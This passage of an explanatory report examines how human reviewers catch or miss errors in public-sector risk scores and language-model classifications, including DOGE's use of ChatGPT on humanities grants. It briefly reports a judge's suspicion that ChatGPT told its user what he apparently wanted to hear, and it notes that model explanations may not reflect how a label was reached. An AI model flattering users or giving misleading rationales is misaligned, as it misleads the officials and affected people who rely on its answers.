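| Met the test for the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Displayed with the label | 66% |
| Displayed with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | around 30% |

Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers investigated those whose scores were falsely low about twice as often as the rest. If workers had relied on the displayed score, the two rates would have been about the same. Even when a displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated families who should have had the label as often as those who correctly received it.

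Workers were less good at discounting scores that were too high. In most of the range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. They discounted inflated scores more at the top of the scale, where they investigated 57% of the families who had received the label by mistake. Some of these investigations may have been justified, because a family with a modest score may still need one based on what the caller reported, and some of the mislabelled families were probably just below the cut-off.

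Outcomes after the investigations suggest that workers had picked out the right families. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose score was falsely low, compared with 15% of the others. This comparison covers only families whom a social worker visited, so it can't show how many children were in danger in the families that call workers decided not to investigate.

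The figures also don't prove that anyone noticed a score was wrong. A worker who had never looked at the score would have investigated Marcus too, because the four earlier reports were in the file. Workers can't have ignored the tool completely, since they investigated more of the highest-risk families as soon as it was introduced, but part of that increase may have come from having to ask a supervisor's permission to close those cases. Whether the worker spotted the error or simply trusted the file makes no difference to Marcus, but it matters to the county, because a worker who had spotted the error could have reported it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the tool had shown them the data behind each score, which suggests that the workers didn't find it. Like the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit, they corrected individual cases without finding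 out what was wrong with the model.

The researchers suggest two main reasons for the good results. Workers could still open the original records, which were correct even when the models had received zeros, and they had time to read them. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records without it. The study could not test either explanation, because everyone worked under the same conditions.

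### Caseworkers who discounted the score

Allegheny's records show what workers decided but not what they said about the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams meet to decide which reports to investigate. As part of a randomised trial, the county showed a risk score to some teams and withheld it from others. It videotaped 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports.

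The Douglas County score also runs from 1 to 20. It uses 460 facts about a child's history to predict whether the child will be removed from home within two years. At the time, a child who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. A child who scored 20 had a 35% chance, and so was still more likely to stay at home.

The teams had instructions to discuss each report and reach a view before opening the score. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, roughly ten of them on the family's history, the new allegation and the first discussion. Asking people to decide before they see the score is a sensible protection against automation bias, but it also makes the score easy to dismiss, because they already have a decision to defend.

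Caseworkers mostly defended their decisions. When the score supported a decision, they said so and moved on, and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team. Caseworkers found mid-range scores useless because they had to choose between investigating and not investigating. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." The screen also displayed the chance of removal from home at each score, so the teams could have agreed on a level of risk that called for an investigation, but no team in the transcripts did.

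When a very high or low score contradicted caseworkers, they looked for faults in the tool. Some of their criticisms were sound. The software had no information about the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a score of 1. Other criticisms were guesses, as when caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model didn't use those records. Several admitted that they hadn't read the training material or didn't know what the scores meant. One team decided against investigating a boy with a score of 19 after a caseworker argued that he wasn't malnourished and that he did get soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". The transcript doesn't show whether the team was right.

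Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In the first, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they reconsidered cuts that, according to the report, might or might not have had an innocent cause. In the second, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another case open. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both times, the score led people to re-examine evidence they already had, which is arguably the best use of a score. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see the score, so dividing two by 207 would understate how often seeing a score changed a decision.

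The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no significant relationship. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that ranges from about 60% lower to 80% higher odds of investigation for a score ten points higher. The result is still surprising, because teams that judged risk well should have investigated more of the high scorers even without knowing the scores, as Allegheny's workers did before they had a tool. Perhaps the Douglas teams gave more weight to the new allegation, on which the model had no data, or perhaps 207 reports were too few to reveal the pattern.

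The Colorado study is therefore a useful check on interpretations of the Allegheny result. Reviewers who distrust every inconvenient score will reject wrong scores, but also correct ones that could have helped a child. The Colorado study did not follow the families afterwards, so it shows that the caseworkers were independent but not whether they were accurate. It also took place in one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them.

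### Trials that gave some officials the score

Eiermann and colleagues report that in the larger Douglas County trial, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. That fits the two changed decisions, which both went from closing a report to acting on it. A caseworker may worry about having to explain later why they closed the file on a child with a score of 20, while investigating a family with a score of 1 is less risky for them.

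*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors could receive a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

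This working paper strengthens the case for showing officials a score, because random assignment rules out many other explanations for the change. De-Arteaga and colleagues could only compare the periods before and after Allegheny introduced its tool. Fewer new reports don't prove that every additional placement was justified, however, because placing a child in foster care, away from the home that prompted the first report, may itself reduce the number of new ones. The trial also tested only whether a working score helped supervisors, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a broken one.

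*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that introducing risk tools into investigations reduced the number of children with officially confirmed maltreatment by only about 1%. The reduction was concentrated among children at relatively low risk, and among Black and Hispanic children. Officials in these counties therefore seem to have responded mainly to low scores, while those in Northampton and Douglas responded to high ones. The tools and the decisions differed, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern everywhere.

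None of these studies suggests that showing officials a score necessarily widens racial gaps in child protection. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it did in Northampton. In Allegheny, workers investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children's cases after the tool arrived, and a slightly larger share of white children's cases. An unchanged gap can still be unfair if decisions were already unfair before officials saw the scores.

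### Why Polish clerks rarely disagreed

Clerks in Poland's employment offices could also reject the group that profiling software chose for a jobseeker, but they rarely did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 classifications. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which combines statistics with documents and interviews, gives a later figure of less than 4%. On either figure, clerks accepted more than 96% of the results, whereas Allegheny's workers closed about a third of the cases that the tool had labelled "mandatory", even though they needed permission to do so.

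Jobseekers in the second group could apply for many kinds of help, such as training or a subsidised job, but job centres had little to offer those in the third. The third group covered about a third of the unemployed, including many people with disabilities, chronic illness or addiction. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system could lead to discrimination and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group.

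In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks who accepted the software's results anyway lacked the time to consider them in detail, and that they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. Clerks had to give a reason for rejecting a result but not for accepting it.

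So the low figure is poor evidence of automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight had focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting people work in. She identifies four kinds of influence on Polish clerks: policy, the organisation, their professionalism and the technology. On this account, training on the dangers of over-reliance would have done little to help a clerk who already thought the result was wrong but had a queue outside and a manager who disliked exceptions.

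HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the jobseeker wanted. It also reports that the three profile groups held 2%, 65% and 33% of unemployed people, while the ministry's revised target was 15%, 70% and 15%. Clerks openly changed fewer than 4% of results, so these changes could not have shrunk the first group from 15% to 2%, even if every change had moved someone out of it. The rest of the difference must have come from the answers that clerks recorded or from jobseekers who didn't resemble those in the pilot, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

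Jobseekers couldn't challenge the computer's decision or demand that a person step in. The Human Rights Commissioner took the scoring system to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then agreed to abolish the scoring by December 2019. The court objected to the legal basis for the data, so the case didn't establish how often clerks had accepted a wrong classification.

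### Experiments with biased advice

Research on automation bias began largely with pilots, who could miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or act on a false alarm even when other instruments showed that nothing was wrong. The studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people relied on automation more when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when they had to answer for their decisions. Other research found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a program after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Much of that work involved forecasts, such as how well a student will do. Child protection is more like forecasting than flying, because no instrument can show for certain what will happen to a child.

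An official might accept advice about one person and reject the same advice about another, which neither tendency explains. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype they hold. They tested both automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

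Their first experiment, with 605 participants, compared responses to a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated that result and also found selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a group stereotype, whoever had given it. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither special deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence.

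The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefit scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants. The absence of automation bias also doesn't mean that people checked the advice well, because they may have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally, and too much.

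De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two studies of real decisions in American courts. In Kentucky bail cases, judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. An accurate score doesn't protect these defendants if judges set it aside mainly for them. In Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Like Allegheny's workers, these judges caught errors in one direction more than the other, so an average rate of errors caught can hide a serious weakness.

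*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from a discriminatory AI system and others with advice from one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own biases still affected their decisions.

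Discrimination is harder to see than a missing record. Suppose a bank's software recommends Anna's loan application less strongly than Paul's. Each recommendation might look reasonable given the applicant's income and debts, and the unfairness may appear only when someone compares hundreds of similar women and men. Allegheny's workers could find the four earlier reports in Marcus's file, but a single loan application contains no such evidence for a loan officer to find. Interviews afterwards showed that participants also put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override recommendations. They worked in business, so officials might behave differently, but an official who handles one file at a time has the same difficulty seeing discrimination.

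Earlier research treated over-reliance mainly as a mental habit of people working with machines. These newer experiments suggest that people can be quite willing to disagree with software and still fail to correct it, because they disagree about the wrong cases, can't see the pattern in its errors, or have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Conditions under which reviewers catch errors

In a short editorial, *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options reviewers have, what data they see, how much time they get and how accountable they are for their decisions. The studies above give some idea of how much each of these factors matters, although none varied them one at a time.

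Reviewers need information that hasn't passed through the same faulty process as the score. Allegheny's workers had it because the zeros reached the models but not the family's file. The Polish software scored answers that the clerk had just typed in, so the clerk could check them only against an impression of the person at the desk. Showing reviewers the data behind a score can help or hurt. If the screen had displayed "earlier reports: 0" beside Marcus's name, a worker who knew the family would have spotted the fault at once, but another might have trusted the zero and never opened the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought either outcome was possible. An agency could get some of the benefits of both showing and withholding the inputs by having workers read the file before they see the score and its inputs.

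At the Douglas County average of 12 minutes per report, a review by five caseworkers uses an hour of staff time. Few benefits offices could spend that long on every claim, but they could vary the time instead of giving every claim a few seconds. The Douglas teams dealt with some clear reports in under five minutes and spent up to 40 on the hardest. A quota that allows the same few minutes for each file would prevent this, even if the average time stayed the same.

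Workload also limits what a reviewer can do with a correct judgment. Allegheny investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more. A worker who overrides a falsely low score to have one family investigated may therefore leave less staff time to investigate another. Better review can direct investigations to the children who need them most, but it doesn't increase the number that staff can carry out.

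Staff in Allegheny, Douglas County and Poland had formal authority to disagree with the software, but clerks in Poland seldom used it. This supports the doubts that Green (2022) raises in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* about rules that simply require oversight. The consequences of disagreeing seem to matter more. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to close high-scoring cases, but supervisors evidently gave it often. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Polish clerks expected blame if they wrongly disagreed with the software, but could point to the computer if they wrongly agreed. A manager could reduce this imbalance by occasionally asking staff why they accepted a result.

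Feedback was the weakest condition everywhere. When an Allegheny worker sends someone to investigate, the visit shows whether the family needed help, but if she closes the case, she may learn that she was wrong only if somebody calls again. The Douglas teams explained away high scores without finding out what later happened to those children, so they could not learn which of their criticisms of the tool were justified. After six months, the county could have shown them what had happened in the cases where they disagreed most with the score. Some cases would probably have shown that the team was right about a fresh injury or a new stepfather, and others that it should have looked again at a score of 19.

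Such feedback becomes more important as experienced staff leave. The workers in the Allegheny study had learned to read a family's records without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. A new worker who has always had a score may never have had to decide about a child like Marcus from the file alone. The county could find out by training new staff on old cases before showing them any scores.

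## Language models that sort grants and contracts

Allegheny County's developers trained their models on four years of past referrals. A general-purpose language model needs only a written instruction, so one person can start classifying cases the same day. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, used such models to pick out government contracts and research grants to cancel.

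### An instruction, a text and a label

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To classify a document with one, a user supplies an instruction (the prompt), the document or an extract, and the labels to choose from. The model generates a reply that contains the label. Nobody writes out the conditions for each label, as in a fixed-rule system, or derives weights from past decisions of the same kind. If the prompt contains a vague term, the model applies a meaning that the user hasn't chosen and can't look up.

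Suppose Ruth runs a harbour museum and has a grant to record the memories of retired dockworkers, some of them immigrants. If an official asks a model whether the project relates at all to diversity, it will probably answer yes, but if he asks whether the project's main purpose is to promote diversity, it will probably answer no. If he submits only the first page of her application, which describes the recording equipment and doesn't mention immigrants, the model may answer no to both questions. A newer model might classify the same project differently, and a provider can change the model behind a product name without the official noticing.

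The model can also give a reason for its label, but that reason is generated text too. It can sound convincing without describing how the model arrived at the label.

### What the Veterans Affairs program read

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE on 17 March. The next day he finished the first version of a program to sort the VA's contracts, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts.

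The program sent each contract to a language model twice, first to extract details such as its total value and then to classify whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. The main test was whether the work directly supported patient care. The prompt also included instructions to flag services that VA staff could easily take over and contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it did not define DEI.

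Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. The opening pages of a government contract contain little about the work itself. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

The prompt's wording caused some of the errors. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the opening lines, in which Lavingia told the model to spare healthcare IT that directly supported patient care. The model classed internet service as "multiple layers removed" from clinical care and flagged it, although doctors and nurses need an internet connection to do their work.

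In another case, the model found none of the details the program asked for and filled every field with "not found". It still flagged the contract for lack of evidence of clinical support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Britain's tax authority made a similar mistake when it treated a missing flight record as evidence that a family had emigrated. Lavingia could have added a third label, "not enough information", and sent those contracts to a person.

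The model also listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A public database already held the correct values. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly. ProPublica found that the clarifications based on past errors all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Even if each change was sensible, together they could only lengthen the list, because none addressed contracts the model had wrongly flagged, such as the one for ceiling lifts.

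### Who reviewed the contracts

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that the VA ended none of them "without human review". He told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output.

Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". He said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before the department cancelled or reduced them. He also said the department wouldn't cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

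The figures are consistent with his account. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, so at least 1,400 of the flagged contracts were still in place, though reviewers may not have reached them yet. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. It is unclear whether the program's label led to those cancellations.

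VA employees said they couldn't tell who made the final decisions. One recalled having just a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. That is enough to explain what a ceiling lift does, but hardly enough to also show that nobody at the VA could maintain it. Both accounts predate Lavingia's program, so they don't show how staff reviewed his list.

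ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. The VA could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of the flagged contracts its reviewers kept, with their reasons.

### One question about humanities grants

Far more is known about DOGE's use of ChatGPT at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives, because people who lost their grants sued. In early April 2025, DOGE staff terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in total. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and depositions (sworn pretrial interviews).

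Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", so NEH staff had rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium or low connection to these subjects, or "N/A" if they saw none. On 12 March two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or reviewed humanities projects. Fox then went through the grants rated "N/A" to find more to terminate.

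He submitted the short description of each grant to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

Fox's instruction asked whether each project "relate[d] at all" to DEI, which is a very low bar for research on history and culture. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, it summarised the project and added "#DEI". The instruction also put the answer before the explanation, so ChatGPT had already answered yes or no when it generated each reason.

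McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers Fox wanted and given them. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Someone could resubmit the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question, then count how many answers changed.

### Who checked the answers and who signed

Fox and Cavanaugh didn't check ChatGPT's answers against the grant applications, the projects' websites or the NEH's earlier reviews. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the amount and whether any money was left. Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the lists of grants to terminate, under the heading "DEI Rationale".

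Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, saw these rationales, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April he told Fox by email that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component. But he also wrote, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When lawyers later showed him several of the rationales, he agreed that they didn't identify anything related to DEI.

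DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside the NEH's official email system. In one version they wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms. They mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. If Ruth had received this letter, she might have spent weeks gathering proof that she had complied, although nobody had accused her of a specific breach.

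*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a lawsuit commentary, claims that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs "wholesale" as the basis for all the terminations. This probably overstates ChatGPT's part. The lists also drew on ratings by NEH staff, and Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot". DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, and McDonald's email implies that DOGE was cancelling some for which even the rationale showed no link to DEI. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that DOGE was also targeting grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. For many projects, ChatGPT's answer seems to have been a justification for a decision that DOGE would have made anyway.

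### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that the terminations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It said that McDonald had made the final decisions and that DOGE had only advised him. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", though he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. The government said that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided "context", according to Ascher, and that any discrimination between viewpoints came from ChatGPT.

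In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views it associated with them. She also found that it had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to terminate NEH grants. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her as calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion, so it couldn't blame the software for the answers.

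McMahon permanently barred the government from carrying out the terminations and ordered it to withdraw the letters. The order did not require immediate payment of the grants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

The ruling doesn't forbid agencies from using a language model to sort grants. If two officials had read every application in full and applied the same criterion, they would presumably have violated the First Amendment too. More careful review of ChatGPT's answers might have saved the study of plastics, but it wouldn't have made the other terminations lawful.

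McMahon could trace the decisions because Fox's spreadsheets contained the question put to ChatGPT and its answers. The government had first given her 27 documents as the complete record, and none mentioned ChatGPT. After she ordered it to supplement the record, it produced about 3,700 more. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has since published transcripts of the depositions. In the VA case, outsiders can read the prompt, which Lavingia put online, but not the reviewers' reasons for keeping or cancelling a contract.

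### Eight versions of the same task

Neither case shows how many labels would have changed if DOGE had worded its prompts differently. Yorke tested this in *Beyond accuracy* (2026) on a less contentious task, sorting 1,200 questions that MPs had asked British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already assigned a topic to each question. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o do the same in eight configurations. The default prompt described every topic and included a coding rule and six worked examples. Other versions left out the examples, asked the model to reason before answering, or told it which historical period the questions came from.

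The configurations agreed with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. But for 24.3% of the questions, the topic depended on the configuration. In 2006, for example, an MP asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five configurations put this under law and crime, as the human coders had, and three put it under social welfare. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different counts of how often MPs ask about crime.

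Two prompts can be about equally accurate and still disagree about whether to mark Ruth's grant for cancellation. An agency that compared only their accuracy might wrongly conclude that it didn't matter which one it used.

Yorke ran the default version five times with the randomness setting at zero, and 5.4% of the questions still changed topic at least once. Agreement between configurations didn't mean that they were right either. For 191 questions, all eight configurations chose the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Repeating a classification can therefore reveal unstable labels, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

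Agencies often plan to have a person check only uncertain outputs. Yorke tested such a rule by extracting a probability from each output and counting how many fell below 0.99, the threshold for sending a case to a reviewer.

| | Default prompt | Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the human coders | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Sent to a reviewer | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Agreed with the human coders, among those not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |

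Across the eight configurations, the share of questions sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. With the default prompt, the reviewer would see 432 questions, including roughly 240 of the 365 on which the model and the human coders disagreed, but with the step-by-step prompt, only 11 questions and almost none of the disagreements. In both cases, the agency could truthfully say that a person checked every output its software had marked as uncertain.

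Yorke cautions that when the model reasons before answering, the software may take the probability from a point before the final answer. The low figure may therefore reflect an extraction error rather than overconfidence caused by reasoning. An agency that made the same error would still send its reviewer only 11 cases.

The experiment covered one model and one task, and the human coders may have been wrong about some questions. Yorke tried 17 configurations but lost the raw outputs, and only eight still have usable results. The five repeat runs took place about five months later, and OpenAI may have changed the model by then, so the runs are an imperfect guide to how much of the 24.3% was due to chance. The review was hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would have corrected.

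Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and human oversight but leave organisations to make important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. Britain's template for describing public-sector algorithms lets an agency leave out the model specification for some off-the-shelf products, so an outsider who wanted to repeat a classification might not know which model to use.

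### What British officials say about relying on AI

Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals about AI in British local government for *Fault Lines* (2026). Participants worried that public servants trusted AI outputs without thinking much about them, and wanted a person to remain involved. One said that AI shouldn't make decisions about benefit payments or claims.

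Another participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the participant thought the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker hadn't read it. The story is second-hand and doesn't specify what Copilot got wrong. The social worker had a good chance of noticing the error because she could compare the summary with the assessment, which she had perhaps carried out herself. A manager who received only the summary couldn't have made that comparison. Fox and Cavanaugh put themselves in a similar position by not opening the grant applications.

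Seventeen interviews can't show how often summaries are wrong or how often staff catch the mistakes. Interviewees can also only report near misses that somebody noticed. The social worker's vigilance may be typical, or a colleague may have remembered it because it was unusual.

Participants also said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and entering sensitive case notes into it. They described a lack of formal training, and one complained that the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Managers can't arrange a review of AI-written summaries if they don't know which summaries AI wrote.

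One participant told Lyu and colleagues that AI had an advantage over officials because people can check a tool for bias but can't look inside someone's mind. Yorke's experiment supports this up to a point, because no official could classify the same 1,200 questions eight times without remembering any of them. But checking a tool requires a record of the prompts and outputs, which a council doesn't have when its staff use ChatGPT in secret.

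## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Petra, an invented benefits officer, reviews claims that software has flagged as suspicious. The software proposes to stop the payments, and she presses a button to agree. She approves 200 of these proposals in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her two minutes and 15 seconds for each. Her screen shows the claimant's name and the amount, but not the reason for the flag. She may reject a flag, but she would have to explain why, and the name and amount give her no basis for an explanation.

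Laws on human involvement differ on when an agency needs a human reviewer like Petra, what she must be able to do, and who has to prove that she did it. Her agency could comply with some of these laws and break others with the same review process.

### When a click is not enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fixed-rule systems as well as statistical models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need an authorising law, because claimants have no contract with it and cannot easily refuse consent.

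Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 covers Petra's case depends on the word "solely". European regulators say human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, quotes their guidelines. Petra has the authority, but she can't use it competently without reasons or records, so her agency is probably making fully automated decisions despite her click.

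That doesn't by itself make them unlawful. If a statute with proper safeguards authorised these decisions, the agency could remove Petra and still comply with Article 22, provided a capable person looked at a claim when the claimant objected.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed one way of avoiding Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

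The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give a person a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the bank's refusal had been the only step that counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

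The ruling matters to public bodies that buy scores from a vendor or receive flags from another agency. If Petra's agency almost never rejects a flag, the flag is arguably the decision, and whoever produces it must comply with Article 22. The Dutch government, in a paper published by the Staten-Generaal, the country's parliament, read the ruling as applying even when a person takes the final decision.

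The court did not say how often a reviewer must disagree with a score to show that she isn't drawing strongly on it. As with the Polish clerks, a high rate of agreement can't show whether she is. The case also didn't involve a single agency that both calculates a score and acts on it, so the ruling's effect on such agencies is less certain.

An Austrian court looked instead at how an organisation supports its reviewers. According to Shoosmiths, the court gave weight to training in independent assessment, routine human scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussion with the people affected and a right to independent review. This is a better test than counting disagreements, and Petra's agency would probably fail it.

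The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the proposal would replace a general ban with rules that make automation easier. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

### Dutch rules for flags and reviewers

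The Dutch data protection authority distinguishes between choosing whom to check and acting on the result. Its October 2024 advice accepted that public bodies may select cases by computer without a specific statute, but only if they investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). A government answer published by the lower house of parliament explains another condition (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The software may be used only to judge whether officials need to act, for example by making enquiries, and the person may face consequences only after meaningful human intervention.

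The Dutch childcare-benefit model would have had trouble meeting that condition, because new applicants got no money while they waited for an official's decision. Petra's agency would have the same problem if the software froze payments until she reached the claim.

Under the regulator's July 2025 guidance, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). Petra can't tell which factors are missing, because she doesn't know which ones the algorithm used. The regulator had earlier warned about symbolic review, time pressure and systems that reviewers can't understand (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Consultation meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision making*, 2025).

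An earlier draft of the guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on scientific literature, the experience of the regulator's own employees and only some court decisions. The regulator's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that organisations commenting on the draft asked about its legal status and wanted clearer definitions, including of a "decision". An agency that ignored the guidance would not automatically be breaking the law, but it would need another way to show that its reviewers' involvement was meaningful.

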